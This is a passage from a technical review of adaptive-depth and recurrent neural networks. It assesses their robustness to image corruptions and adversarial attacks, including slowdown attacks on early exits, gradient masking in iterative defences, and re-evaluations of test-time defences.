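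*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) tested how adversarial images affect stopping at a confidence threshold. The researchers added exits to standard CIFAR-10 classifiers and calculated each network's "efficacy", which is close to 1 when most images exit very early and 0 when none does. An ordinary attack that raises the average loss over all exits cut ResNet-56's accuracy from 87% to 1% and raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. The network therefore used less computation on the attacked images than on clean ones, which is the opposite of what premise 4 requires.

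### Early exits on corrupted images

Common corruptions cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) added six early exits to ResNet-56 and VGG-16. They first calculated the accuracy of an ideal rule that knows the correct label and stops at the first correct exit. On CIFAR-10-C, the standard ResNet-56 classified 66.7% of images correctly, and the ideal rule would reach 80.1%.

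This ideal score is generous because it counts an image as correct if any of seven answers is right. Seven independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right answer 52% of the time.

The ideal rule would use 44% of the full network's computation on corrupted images and 26% on clean ones. Most of this difference comes from images that no exit classifies correctly, for which the network runs to the end. For images that some exit classifies correctly, the averages are about 30% for corrupted images and 23% for clean ones. Corrupted images therefore need somewhat more computation, which gives premise 2 modest support.

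Rules that a real network could use gained much less than the ideal rule. Those based on confidence, patience or similar training images saved computation, but they improved accuracy on corrupted images by only about one point over the last layer. Their gap to the ideal rule was on average five points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones. Stricter thresholds didn't close the gap, because fewer images stopped before their first correct exit but more stopped after it with a wrong answer.

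Mehra and colleagues attribute the early departures mainly to poor calibration. In a well-calibrated network, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Corruption made the confidence at every exit less reliable. When they improved calibration with AugMix, a training method that adds mixtures of altered copies of each image, both kinds of error became less common. Adapting the network's normalisation statistics to the corrupted images raised accuracy by about ten points but hardly changed how often images left at the wrong exit. The halting rule contributed much less to robustness than these changes did.

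### Early exits with adversarial training

In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) combined an entropy threshold with adversarial training in a design they call RDI-Nets. They added six early exits to ResNet-38 and two to MobileNetV2, and trained every exit on both clean and adversarial images.

Robustness depended heavily on the choice of adversarial training images. When Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-38 only against attacks on its last exit, it classified 42.7% of images correctly under that attack but only 5.6% under an attack on its second exit. Their best method attacks each exit separately, then trains on the resulting image that most raises the average loss over all exits.

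The table compares networks trained this way with adversarially trained networks that have no early exits. Computation is measured in millions of multiplications per image.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 83.62 | 42.29 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-38 with early exits | 83.79 | 43.32 | 57.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.42 | 46.92 | 86.9 |
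| MobileNetV2 with early exits | 84.91 | 46.99 | 60.8 |

The early exits saved 27% and 30% of the computation, and 34% on MNIST digits. These savings are a clearer result than the gains in robust accuracy, which were one point for ResNet-38 and 0.07 points (about seven of the 10,000 test images) for MobileNetV2.

The attacks were white-box, with 20 gradient steps and a bound of 8/255. Hu and colleagues tried nine versions of the attack on the ResNet and five on the MobileNet, each on the whole test set, and reported the lowest accuracy. The reported robust accuracies are probably too high, because an attacker who tried every version on each image and kept any that succeeded could lower them further. Also, none of the nine versions took the halting rule into account, for example by making the weakest exit the first one confident enough to answer.

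The small gain in robustness also may not come from halting. It could come from training the network with seven losses, one for each exit, and Hu and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble of classifiers that share layers. Their training did improve how the network distributed its computation, as adversarial images ran to the last exit more often than under their other training methods.

### Attacks on the amount of computation

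A perturbation can also target the amount of computation instead of the answer. If a small change to the image keeps every exit from passing its confidence threshold, the image goes through the whole network. The owner pays for the full computation, and the user waits longer.

Hong and colleagues tested such slowdown attacks with pixel changes of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 in VGG-16 and from 0.89 to 0.06 in MSDNet, a network designed for early exits. In a simulation with MSDNet's first exit on a small device and the rest of the network on a server, they raised the share of images sent to the server from 5% to 96%.

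The attack usually lowered accuracy as well, but not always. One version left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02, so an owner who monitored only the answers might not notice it. Images made to slow MSDNet also cut SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to 32%, even though SkipNet has no exits and saves computation by skipping blocks.

Adversarial training helped only partly. The table gives efficacy and accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. All the defended versions started from an adversarially trained network, but their exits were trained on different images.

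| Images used to train the exits | Clean images | Slowdown attack | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only, no defence | 0.77, 89% | 0.01, 13% | 0.85, 10% |
| Ordinary adversarial images | 0.53, 72% | 0.32, 70% | 0.47, 35% |
| Slowdown images | 0.74, 72% | 0.44, 67% | 0.82, 14% |
| Both | 0.61, 73% | 0.33, 70% | 0.63, 23% |

Ordinary adversarial training restored some of the computational savings under a slowdown attack but reduced them on clean images. It also made the network use slightly more computation on images under ordinary attack than on clean ones, which is consistent with the behaviour of RDI-Nets. Training on slowdown images preserved more of the savings but left the network easy to fool. Combining the two kinds of training did not give the advantages of both.

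These were all single-pass networks. The same kind of attack could make an iterative network run to its step limit, and the extra steps could also produce a wrong answer if the network's accuracy falls when it runs too long.

### Learned gates in looped transformers

Looped transformers usually learn when to stop through a PonderNet-style gate. The experiments in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separate two effects of this gate. It chooses the stopping step, and because $q_t$ multiplies the loss at step $t$, it also determines how much each step's answer counts in training. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the network could run its block up to six times. The gates tracked difficulty, giving longer expressions a higher probability of stopping at later loops.

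The comparison networks had no gate. Their training gave each loop's answer a fixed weight, the same for every loop or larger for early ones. After training, they stopped either after the same number of loops for every expression or when the gap between the two highest answer scores passed a threshold. The table gives the average number of loops needed for 95% accuracy. For the gates, the two columns refer to the target distribution $\pi$.

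| Stopping rule | Equal weights | More weight on early loops |
|---|---|---|
| Same number for every input | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Confidence threshold | 2.19 | 1.38 |
| Learned gate, one layer | 4.49 | 2.80 |
| Learned gate, two layers | 4.30 | 3.58 |

The learned gates were about as efficient as a fixed number of loops when all loops were weighted equally, and less efficient when early loops were weighted more heavily. Stopping at a confidence threshold took about half as many loops as the fixed number, so premise 4 held on this task without a learned gate.

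A further experiment traced the problem to training the network with a gate. New gates worked well when added to a finished network that had trained without one, but did no better than the original gate when added to a network that had trained with one. A gate can therefore give harder inputs more steps and still perform badly, because the network's answers at those steps are poor.

The paper also tests Ouro, a family of looped language models that run a shared block up to four times. On four question-answering benchmarks, the gate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model stopped after an average of 2.5 to 3.2 loops and scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than running all four. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of twelve comparisons, and in three of those five it also used less compute. Many of these differences were small.

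You, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*. They converted an existing 1.7-billion-parameter language model to Ouro's design and measured how much a second loop helped with each token. The second loop lowered the loss by more than 0.001 for only about a quarter of tokens. It raised the loss by more than 0.001 for 21.7% and changed it by at most that much for the remaining 52.3%. Training a gate afterwards reduced the computation the looped model needed, but at equal computation it was still less accurate than the original model on competition mathematics.

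Their alternative, TaH2, trains the halting rule on the measured benefit of another loop. When the rule stops at a token during training, the model runs one more loop anyway to measure whether the loss falls. A token then counts as difficult only if more computation is likely to help, so one that stays uncertain however long the model runs should not use up extra loops. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks and computation per token relative to the original design.

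| Model | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| No looping | 37.7 | 1.00 |
| Two loops for every token | 39.4 | 1.99 |
| Up to two loops, chosen per token | 40.6 | 1.21 |
| Four loops for every token | 40.3 | 3.97 |
| Up to four loops, chosen per token | 40.9 | 1.47 |

Choosing the number of loops for each token gave higher accuracy with much less computation than using a fixed number. The adaptive and fixed-loop models were trained separately, so better training may explain part of the gain. The benchmarks also contain no prompts designed to mislead the halting rule. On ordinary text that the model had not trained on, a second loop tended to reduce the loss more when the rule favoured it more strongly, and the average benefit was close to zero near the stopping threshold.

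## Noise, blur and occlusion in images

A halting rule can help with corrupted photographs only if extra steps improve the answers. Papers on robust recurrent networks often compare a recurrent network's final answers with those of a single-pass network and credit recurrence with the whole difference. Let $A_0$ be the single-pass network's accuracy on corrupted images, $A_1$ the recurrent network's accuracy at its first readout, and $A_T$ its accuracy after $T$ steps. Then

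$$A_T - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_T - A_1).$$

The difference in the first bracket comes from architecture and training, and only the difference in the second comes from extra steps at inference. If the three accuracies are 40%, 50% and 52%, for example, the extra steps account for two of the twelve percentage points gained.

### Occluded objects

Partly hidden objects are a natural test for recurrent networks, because the visible parts can help interpret the rest. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte compared recurrent and single-pass networks on occluded and noisy images. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues cite it in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (2025) as one of several papers in which recurrent networks did better on such images. They add that its comparison of lateral with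 top-down connections had mixed results, and that its networks differed in their number of parameters. Most work of this kind also trained only one network of each design, although networks of the same design can differ substantially because of their random starting weights.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, reported accuracy after every pass, so both brackets can be calculated. They started from VGG16, a single-pass network whose layers fall into five stages, and added lateral connections and three top-down loops between neighbouring stages. The network works as follows:

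1. On the first pass, the image goes through the layers as in an ordinary VGG16, with the loops switched off.
2. At the end of three of the stages, the network combines lateral and top-down signals into a correction.
3. On the next pass, it adds each correction to what the layer computes from below, then calculates new corrections.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the network on ImageNet with four passes after the first. If it stops after one pass, it has the same layers, parameter count and computation as VGG16, so both comparisons are well matched.

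The occlusion test used 4,507 pictures of six kinds of vehicle, each partly covered by unrelated objects. The noise test used ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, whose strength was measured as the width of the noise distribution relative to the full range of pixel values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | VGG16 | First pass | After four more passes | Share of gain in first pass |
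|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded vehicles | 34.5 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 96% |
| 50% noise | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 96% |
| 40% noise | 24.0 | 28.6 | 29.1 | 90% |
| 10% noise | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 94% |
| Clean ImageNet | 71.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 86% |

On occluded vehicles, the recurrent network beat VGG16 by 16.2 points, and it already led by 15.5 points before any feedback reached its layers. On noisy images, the extra passes never hurt performance, but they added at most half a point.

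### Feedback as an aid to training

The loops therefore seem to have worked mainly by changing the weights the network learned. At the heaviest noise level, 50%, a network trained with just one feedback pass scored 17.9%, close to the 18.2% of the network trained with four. The difference was larger at 10% noise, where they scored 66.5% and 67.6%.

To find out what retraining had changed, Yan and colleagues looked at activity patterns in a middle layer for 99 ImageNet classes. The patterns form clusters, many of which correspond to parts of objects, such as an eye. When the images were noisy, the retrained first pass assigned more patches to their original clusters than VGG16 did. The clusters were about as important for recognition as before. Yan and colleagues suggest that during training, feedback brought information about the object to the earlier layers and helped them learn to map noisy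 patches to the right cluster. The measurements fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

Part of the first-pass gain could come from longer training, because the paper doesn't describe a VGG16 fine-tuned for as long without loops. A version with only top-down connections counts against this, since it also trained with four further passes, yet its first pass scored 11.3% at 50% noise, worse than VGG16.

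Four more passes raised the top-down version's accuracy from 11.3% to 16.1%, and from 21.5% to 27.5% at 40% noise. With only lateral connections, accuracy at 50% noise rose from 15.1% to 16.0%. Premise 3, that extra steps move the state towards the right answer, therefore held most clearly for the top-down version. But the full network was more accurate on its first pass than either version was after all its passes, so a large gain from extra steps can mean that training has made the first answer poor.

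In the table that compares these versions, the full network's first-pass results at 10% and 20% noise are identical to VGG16's to three decimal places, but another table in the paper gives them as 67.5% and 56.7%. This is probably a copying error, and the two tables agree at the higher noise levels.

### Conv-LiGRU on 15 kinds of corruption

Tran and colleagues, whose rotation task for choosing the number of steps came up in connection with halting, attribute the robustness of their networks to longer thinking. Their Conv-LiGRU updates its state by

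$$h_t = z_t \odot \tilde h_t + (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1},$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state, $z_t$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the values one by one. If a value in the old state is 2, the proposal is 6 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 3. Both the gate and the proposal depend on the previous state and on the output of the first layer, which provides a form of input injection. The older Conv-GRU has a second gate that can erase parts of the previous state before the network computes the proposal. Tran and colleagues removed it to keep information from getting lost between steps.

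The single-pass baseline is a ResNet with 24 convolutional blocks and 7.8 million parameters. Conv-GRU has 1.6 million parameters and Conv-LiGRU has 1.3 million. The recurrent networks took about as many steps as the ResNet has blocks, but a step and a block may require different amounts of computation, so the comparison matches depth only roughly and does not match computation.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, averaged within each of the benchmark's four corruption groups. The networks that took two or three steps were trained with Adaptive Computation Time.

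| Corruptions | ResNet | Conv-GRU, 3 steps | Conv-GRU, about 20 steps | Conv-LiGRU, 2 steps | Conv-LiGRU, about 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Blur | 31.5 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| Weather | 41.9 | 56.1 | 60.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Digital | 35.4 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| All 15 types | 39.58 | 49.89 | 51.47 | 50.42 | 52.54 |

Conv-GRU leads the ResNet by 11.9 points after about 20 steps, but the three-step network already leads by 10.3. Conv-LiGRU reaches 10.8 points of its 13.0-point lead after two steps. The three-step network stopped at the same step for every corruption type, so it is in effect a shallow single-pass network with shared weights, gates and input injection. Most of the advantage therefore cannot come from running more steps on harder images.

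The short and long networks were trained separately, so the 1.6-point difference between the two versions of Conv-GRU mixes the effects of extra steps and different training. Tran and colleagues also report only one score per network, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary with new starting weights.

Noise is an exception to the general pattern. On the three noise corruptions, the short recurrent networks barely beat the ResNet, and the long ones did another four to six points better. All the networks had been trained with mild Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest severity in the benchmark. Longer processing thus appeared to help most with a stronger form of a familiar corruption. It made little difference on blur, where lengthening Conv-GRU's processing lowered accuracy from 38.0% to 35.4% for defocus blur and from 38.7% to 35.8%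 for motion blur. On low-contrast images, accuracy fell from 18.9% to 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The gated networks' advantage depends on their particular architecture, and recurrence alone doesn't account for it. Another recurrent network in the same experiment, which follows the design of Bansal and colleagues and has input injection but no gates, scored 42.8% after an average of 21 steps. On impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it scored 23.8%, compared with 42.8% for the ResNet.

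The ResNet is also a weak baseline. It classified only 50.1% of the brightened images correctly, compared with 73.5% for Conv-LiGRU. The standard single-pass network of Kireev and colleagues averaged 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C over all five severities. That average isn't comparable with the ResNet's, because the highest severity alone is a harder test, but the 35-point difference is large enough that a much stronger single-pass network may be possible.

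Tran and colleagues also measured accuracy after each step. In an example with noisy images, a recurrent network reached 60% accuracy after six steps at severity 3 and after 13 steps at severity 5, which they take as evidence that harder images need more computation. This is weaker support for premise 2 than it seems. If accuracy at severity 5 is lower at every step, it will reach any fixed threshold later, even if both curves level off at the same step. The loss also covered only the answer at step 30, the last step used in training, so it did not directly encourage readable early states. The separately trained short networks suggest that good answers are possible much sooner.

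The network used one number of steps for each corruption type, set by the rotation task, rather than choosing a number for each image. The results on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, follow the same order as before, with 17.6% for the ResNet, 23.3% for Conv-GRU and 24.3% for Conv-LiGRU.

### Matched recurrent networks with and without top-down feedback

Greco and colleagues controlled more of these differences. They built two recurrent networks with three convolutional layers, each with lateral connections and ten time steps. One also had a top-down connection from the last layer to the first, so they gave the other wider layers to bring both to about 1.6 million parameters. They trained each kind with and without dropout, which randomly silences units during training, here half of them at every step. For each of the four combinations, they trained ten networks with different starting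 weights.

The networks were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, without any altered copies. The loss included the answers at all ten steps, so training rewarded early correct answers, which it did not do for Tran and colleagues' longer networks. On clean test images, all four kinds of network averaged about 70% accuracy, and those without top-down feedback did slightly better.

On noisy images, top-down feedback helped only the networks trained with dropout, a training method that adds no steps at inference. In those networks, feedback raised peak accuracy and reduced the decline at later steps, but in networks trained without dropout, it made performance worse as the noise increased. Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most robust of the four combinations.

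Greco and colleagues propose that dropout spreads information over many units while feedback stabilises the activity of the whole group. They estimated how many independent factors are needed to describe the first layer's activity. Adding the top-down signal lowered this number on clean, noisy and adversarial images alike only in networks trained with dropout. This agrees with their explanation, though networks can differ in this number for other reasons.

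The noise test favours repetition because, unlike CIFAR-10-C, it gave the networks a new random sample of noise at every step. Averaging ten independent samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.8 to about 0.25, although averaging was somewhat less effective here because the experimenters clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The networks could therefore have improved over steps by averaging the new samples, which they couldn't do with a single corrupted photograph. A single-pass network that received the average of the ten images would also benefit.

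For their adversarial test, Greco and colleagues trained a separate two-layer network and used its gradient to make one change to each image. The recurrent networks then received the same changed image at every step. The changes were between 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel value, a range that includes the usual bound of 8/255, or about 0.03. Networks with both feedback and dropout again kept the highest accuracy as the changes grew. Without dropout, feedback helped against the larger changes, although it had hurt under random noise. But this is a one-step transfer attack without access to the recurrent networks, so it provides little evidence about premise 5, which concerns an attacker who knows the network and its loop. Yan and colleagues also used a one-step attack. It left an undefended VGG16 with 42.5% accuracy, while their network scored 47.2% on its first pass and 47.9% after four more.

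When the networks could stop as soon as their uncertainty fell below a threshold, those with feedback and dropout finished about twice as fast as those with neither, but their accuracy was roughly 10% lower. Greco and colleagues consider this the best trade-off because their score weights speed and accuracy equally. A score based mostly on accuracy would rank the networks differently.

All four kinds of network are recurrent, so the experiment isolates top-down feedback but doesn't compare iteration with a single pass.

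### Deep Feedback Models

A larger loop sends the output of the whole network back to its input. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, split the network's state into one part for the answer and another, $v$, for feedback. On every pass the network receives the image $x$ together with $v$, and adds its output to the state with a shrinking weight. For classification, with the settings they used, this amounts to

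$$h(T) = h(0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e^{-t} F\big(x, v(t)\big).$$

With five passes, the weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. The first pass has 64% of the total weight and the last two together have about 4%, so late passes can change the answer only if their outputs are much larger or the top candidates are nearly tied. The state settles because the weights shrink, regardless of what the network computes, so stability doesn't depend on the update being a contraction.

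Calhas and Oliveira compared this network with the single-pass ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained and tested both networks with Gaussian noise and averaged the scores over five training runs.

| Noise | ResNet-18 | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.31% | 41.83% | 5.52 points |
| Highest level tested | 26.04% | 27.80% | 1.76 points |

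The claim that the network with feedback is more robust is based on its higher accuracy at every noise level. However, it also lost more accuracy to noise, 14.0 points compared with 10.3 for the single-pass network. The single-pass network would therefore score better on a relative measure like that of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which subtracts the error on clean images. The network with feedback is a better classifier in general, and it runs the main network five times for each image, compared with once for the baseline. A ResNet with five times the computation might match its accuracy.

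A second experiment, by Calhas and Oliveira, has a better control. They trained versions based on ResNet-50 on clean retinal photographs and tested them under eight corruptions. The control made the same number of passes with the same parameters and computation, but its feedback was set to zero after the first pass. Scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | Control without feedback | With feedback |
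|---|---|---|---|
| Lower brightness | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Lower contrast | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| Defocus blur | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Motion blur | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Pixelation | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| JPEG compression | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.714 |
| Speckle noise | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Average | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

Feedback raised the average score on corrupted images by 0.009 over the control's. Most of this gain came from images with altered brightness and contrast, while scores improved by 0.005 or less under blur and not at all under Gaussian noise. The control scored slightly higher on uncorrupted retinal images, 0.725 compared with 0.722, so a better clean score doesn't explain the feedback network's advantage under corruption. But the standard deviation between training runs on the uncorrupted images was at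 least 0.012, which is larger than the average gain. Another recurrent network, which has no connection from its output back to its input, averaged 0.694.

Calhas and Oliveira report that the network with feedback was significantly better than the control (p = 0.015). But the average difference across their five datasets of clean medical images was about zero, so the advantage comes from the corrupted images. All eight corruptions use the same retinal photographs, so a test that treats the results as independent will overstate the certainty.

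The control also computes the same output on every later pass. By the formula above, a pass depends only on the image and the feedback, and the control fixes the feedback at zero. The extra passes therefore mainly rescale the result. Iterative refinement cannot explain the control's small lead over ResNet-50, which could come from other differences between the networks or from chance.

The comparison is evidence that feedback helps, but Calhas and Oliveira don't report accuracy after each pass, so it doesn't show whether the extra passes help at test time. The loops could instead have improved the weights during training, as they did for Yan and colleagues. Stopping the trained network after its first pass would help to decide between these explanations, provided that pass produces a readable answer.

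*Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025), an earlier test of the same idea, reported a far larger difference. The networks had to mark the pixels of an irregular polygon in a noisy synthetic image. Averaged over noise levels, the network with feedback had an F1 score, a measure of overlap with the true polygon, of about 0.84, compared with about 0.33 for a single-pass U-Net. Both networks trained on only 200 images for ten rounds, and each was tested at the noise level it was trained on. In the paper's high-noise example, the U-Net marked every pixel as part of the polygon. That looks more like a failure to learn the task in the time allowed than a limit of single-pass networks. Feedback may have made training easier, which would be useful but is not evidence that extra steps clean up an image.

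### Looped vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a cleaner comparison, because a looped network and an ordinary stack of distinct blocks can use the same block design, training recipe and amount of computation. Byra and colleagues found that the looped network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at the standard width. At a larger size, with 24 steps instead of 12, the difference almost disappeared. The looped network scored 0.805 with 14.6 million parameters, and the ordinary one scored 0.808 with 304.3 million.

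Byra and colleagues also stopped the 12-step network after each step. Accuracy on clean ImageNet stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. They checked whether the network attended most strongly to a point inside the object. Its best attention head did so most often around the middle of the run, then became less precise while accuracy kept improving.

For this network, the second bracket would account for nearly all of the accuracy, since its first readout is poor even on clear photographs. This would not show a gain in robustness. An ordinary transformer stopped after three of its twelve blocks would also give a poor answer, because it was trained to answer only at the end. A network like this can't save steps on easy images unless it is trained to answer early. A direct test of robustness could run Byra and colleagues' pairs of networks on ImageNet-C, with a readout after every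 step, and add a looped network trained to answer in three or four steps.

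## Why iterative defences have looked stronger than they are

ImageNet-C tests every network on the same corrupted photographs, but an adversarial test has to search for new perturbations for each network. A loop can make that search fail without making the network harder to fool. Researchers can then mistake the failed search for evidence of premise 5, that an attacker can't steer the extra steps as easily as a single pass.

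### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Let $\delta_a(x)$ be the permitted change that attack $a$ makes to image $x$. Then

$$P\big(N(x+\delta_a(x)) = y\big) \;\ge\; P\big(N(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big).$$

A model's measured accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. If one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 45%, the true value is at most 45%. It is below 45% if the weaker attack succeeds on some images where the stronger one fails.

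Even in a network without a loop, accuracy can be far higher under a weak attack than under a stronger one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a single-pass CIFAR-10 classifier trained on images altered by one large gradient step. The classifier correctly labelled 71% of clean images and 77% of images altered by a single gradient step within the usual 8/255 bound. An attack that took 25 smaller steps within the same bound reduced its accuracy to 0%.

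A network is more robust if an image has to change more before the network misclassifies it. Gradient masking leaves the required change as small as before, but the gradient no longer points towards it. When Gomes moved images along the gradient in networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply and then fell again, so a single large step overshot the images that would have fooled the network.

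Some results are warning signs of masking because they make no sense for a robust network. A black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, or a single-step attack better than a multi-step one. Accuracy may stay the same when the attacker can make larger changes, or stay above zero when the changes are unlimited.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, and it can undo even simple defences that have no loop. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on 60 web-shop pages that an attacker had altered. With the images compressed as JPEGs, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

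### How a loop hides the gradient

A gradient-based attack needs to know how a small change in the input affects the final answer. If the input is the starting state, the chain rule gives a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial h(T)}{\partial h(0)} = J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 J_0,$$

where $J_t$ is the derivative of the update at step $t$. Over many steps, such a product tends to become extremely small or extremely large.

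For example, let $h(0) = x$ and repeat the update $h \leftarrow \tanh(2h)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Positive inputs converge to an attractor near 0.96 and negative ones to an attractor near −0.96. An attacker can reverse the answer for an input of 0.2 by lowering it by slightly more than 0.2. But after ten steps, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is only about 0.000006 at 0.2, and after 70 steps single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. At an input of 0, the derivative after ten steps is 1,024. The gradient is almost zero nearly everywhere and very large at the boundary, so it is little help in finding an attack, even though the iterations have not moved the boundary any further away.

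Some loops contain operations without a useful derivative, such as trimming a change back to a permitted size. A tester can replace the missing derivative with an approximation, for instance by treating the whole loop as if it returned its input unchanged. The approximation can work poorly when the loop has many iterations.

An approximate gradient can also point the wrong way. Equilibrium networks usually rely on the implicit derivative, which is correct only at a fixed point. For example, the update $f(h, x) = 1.5h + x$ has its fixed point at $-2x$, so the implicit derivative is −2. But three updates starting from zero give $x$, $2.5x$ and $4.75x$, which move away from the fixed point, and the true derivative after the third is +4.75. An attack that used the implicit derivative would therefore push the input in the wrong direction.

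Finally, a defence that uses random numbers produces a different gradient each time it runs on the same image. Averaging over 200 runs reduces the random part about 14-fold, but the test then takes 200 times as long.

### A neural differential equation

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found this kind of problem in their own defence method. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, describes how the hidden state changes continuously over time, and a numerical solver computes those changes in small steps. With the simplest solver and a step size of 1, the model becomes a residual network.

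Huang and colleagues designed their equation so that a small input error would stay bounded, however long the solver ran. They replaced only the first layer of a residual network with a block based on this equation and trained the network without adversarial images. It correctly classified 91.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and 62.35% under a 20-step gradient attack with a bound of about 8/255. A comparable residual network with adversarial training scored 76.29% on clean images and 45.24% under attack.

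They then looked for the cause of this surprisingly good result. Their solver set the size of each step from an estimate of its own error, and they found that such solvers can mask the gradient when the error tolerance is loose. The masking didn't stop a gradient attack with a different loss function or an attack that used no gradients. They concluded that the robustness of such networks comes mainly from masking.

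Their stability theorem doesn't contradict this conclusion. It guarantees that small enough changes to the input have small effects, but not that a change of 8/255 is small enough to leave the predicted class unchanged. In the simplified linear version of their block, an error keeps its length, so the block doesn't remove it.

### Nine defences tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that add an iterative procedure to a static model at inference. A static model is a network with fixed parameters that classifies an image in one pass. Two of the defences, the stable neural ODE and closed-loop control, adjust the network's internal states, which makes them the most similar to iterative networks. The other seven use purification, which alters the image before the static model classifies it.

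Each defence adds a procedure at inference to a static model that can also run alone, so comparing the scores with and without the procedure shows fairly directly what it contributes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent and computing time relative to the static model. The perturbation bound is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | Time | Reported | Re-measured | Static model alone |
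|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Raising the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Manifold transformation | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
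| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The original claim for closed-loop control was 50%. Croce and colleagues had to train their own version, which scored 34.5% when they repeated the original test.

Five of the nine defences started from a robust static model, and none improved it. Four made it weaker: the stable neural ODE, the method that raises the loss for all classes, AID-purifier and contrastive purification. The fifth, the anti-adversary, made no difference.

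The remaining four did raise robust accuracy, but the static models they started from had almost none. Score-based purification gained the most, 33.7 points, but took 176 times as much computing time. Its robust accuracy was still below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the single-pass network from the 2017 paper that established adversarial training.

Some of the losses are small. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so the neural ODE's loss of 1.7 points amounts to 17 images. But the re-measured scores are upper bounds on robustness, and the true losses could be larger, because attacks on these defences are less developed than attacks on ordinary networks.

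### Why the original tests failed

For several defences, the original researchers attacked the static model and then gave the resulting images to the defended one. They often used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that by default returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. It often fails when the static model is already robust, so most of the images in these tests were unaltered.

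Croce and colleagues instead attacked the stable neural ODE with perturbations that raised the static model's loss as far as possible, even if they didn't fool the static model. This lowered the neural ODE's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2% without needing gradients through the differential equation. With a larger static model, the neural ODE's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the static model alone.

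Closed-loop control adds corrections to each layer's activity to keep it close to patterns from clean images. Its designers considered an adaptive attack infeasible, partly because they thought an attacker would have to drive all the corrections to zero, but the defence can also fail when they aren't zero. Croce and colleagues ran the defence to compute its corrections, then held them fixed and took the gradient of the final pass. An attack using this gradient cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, even though the gradient ignored most of the loop. A stronger search with the same approximation cut accuracy to 5.6%.

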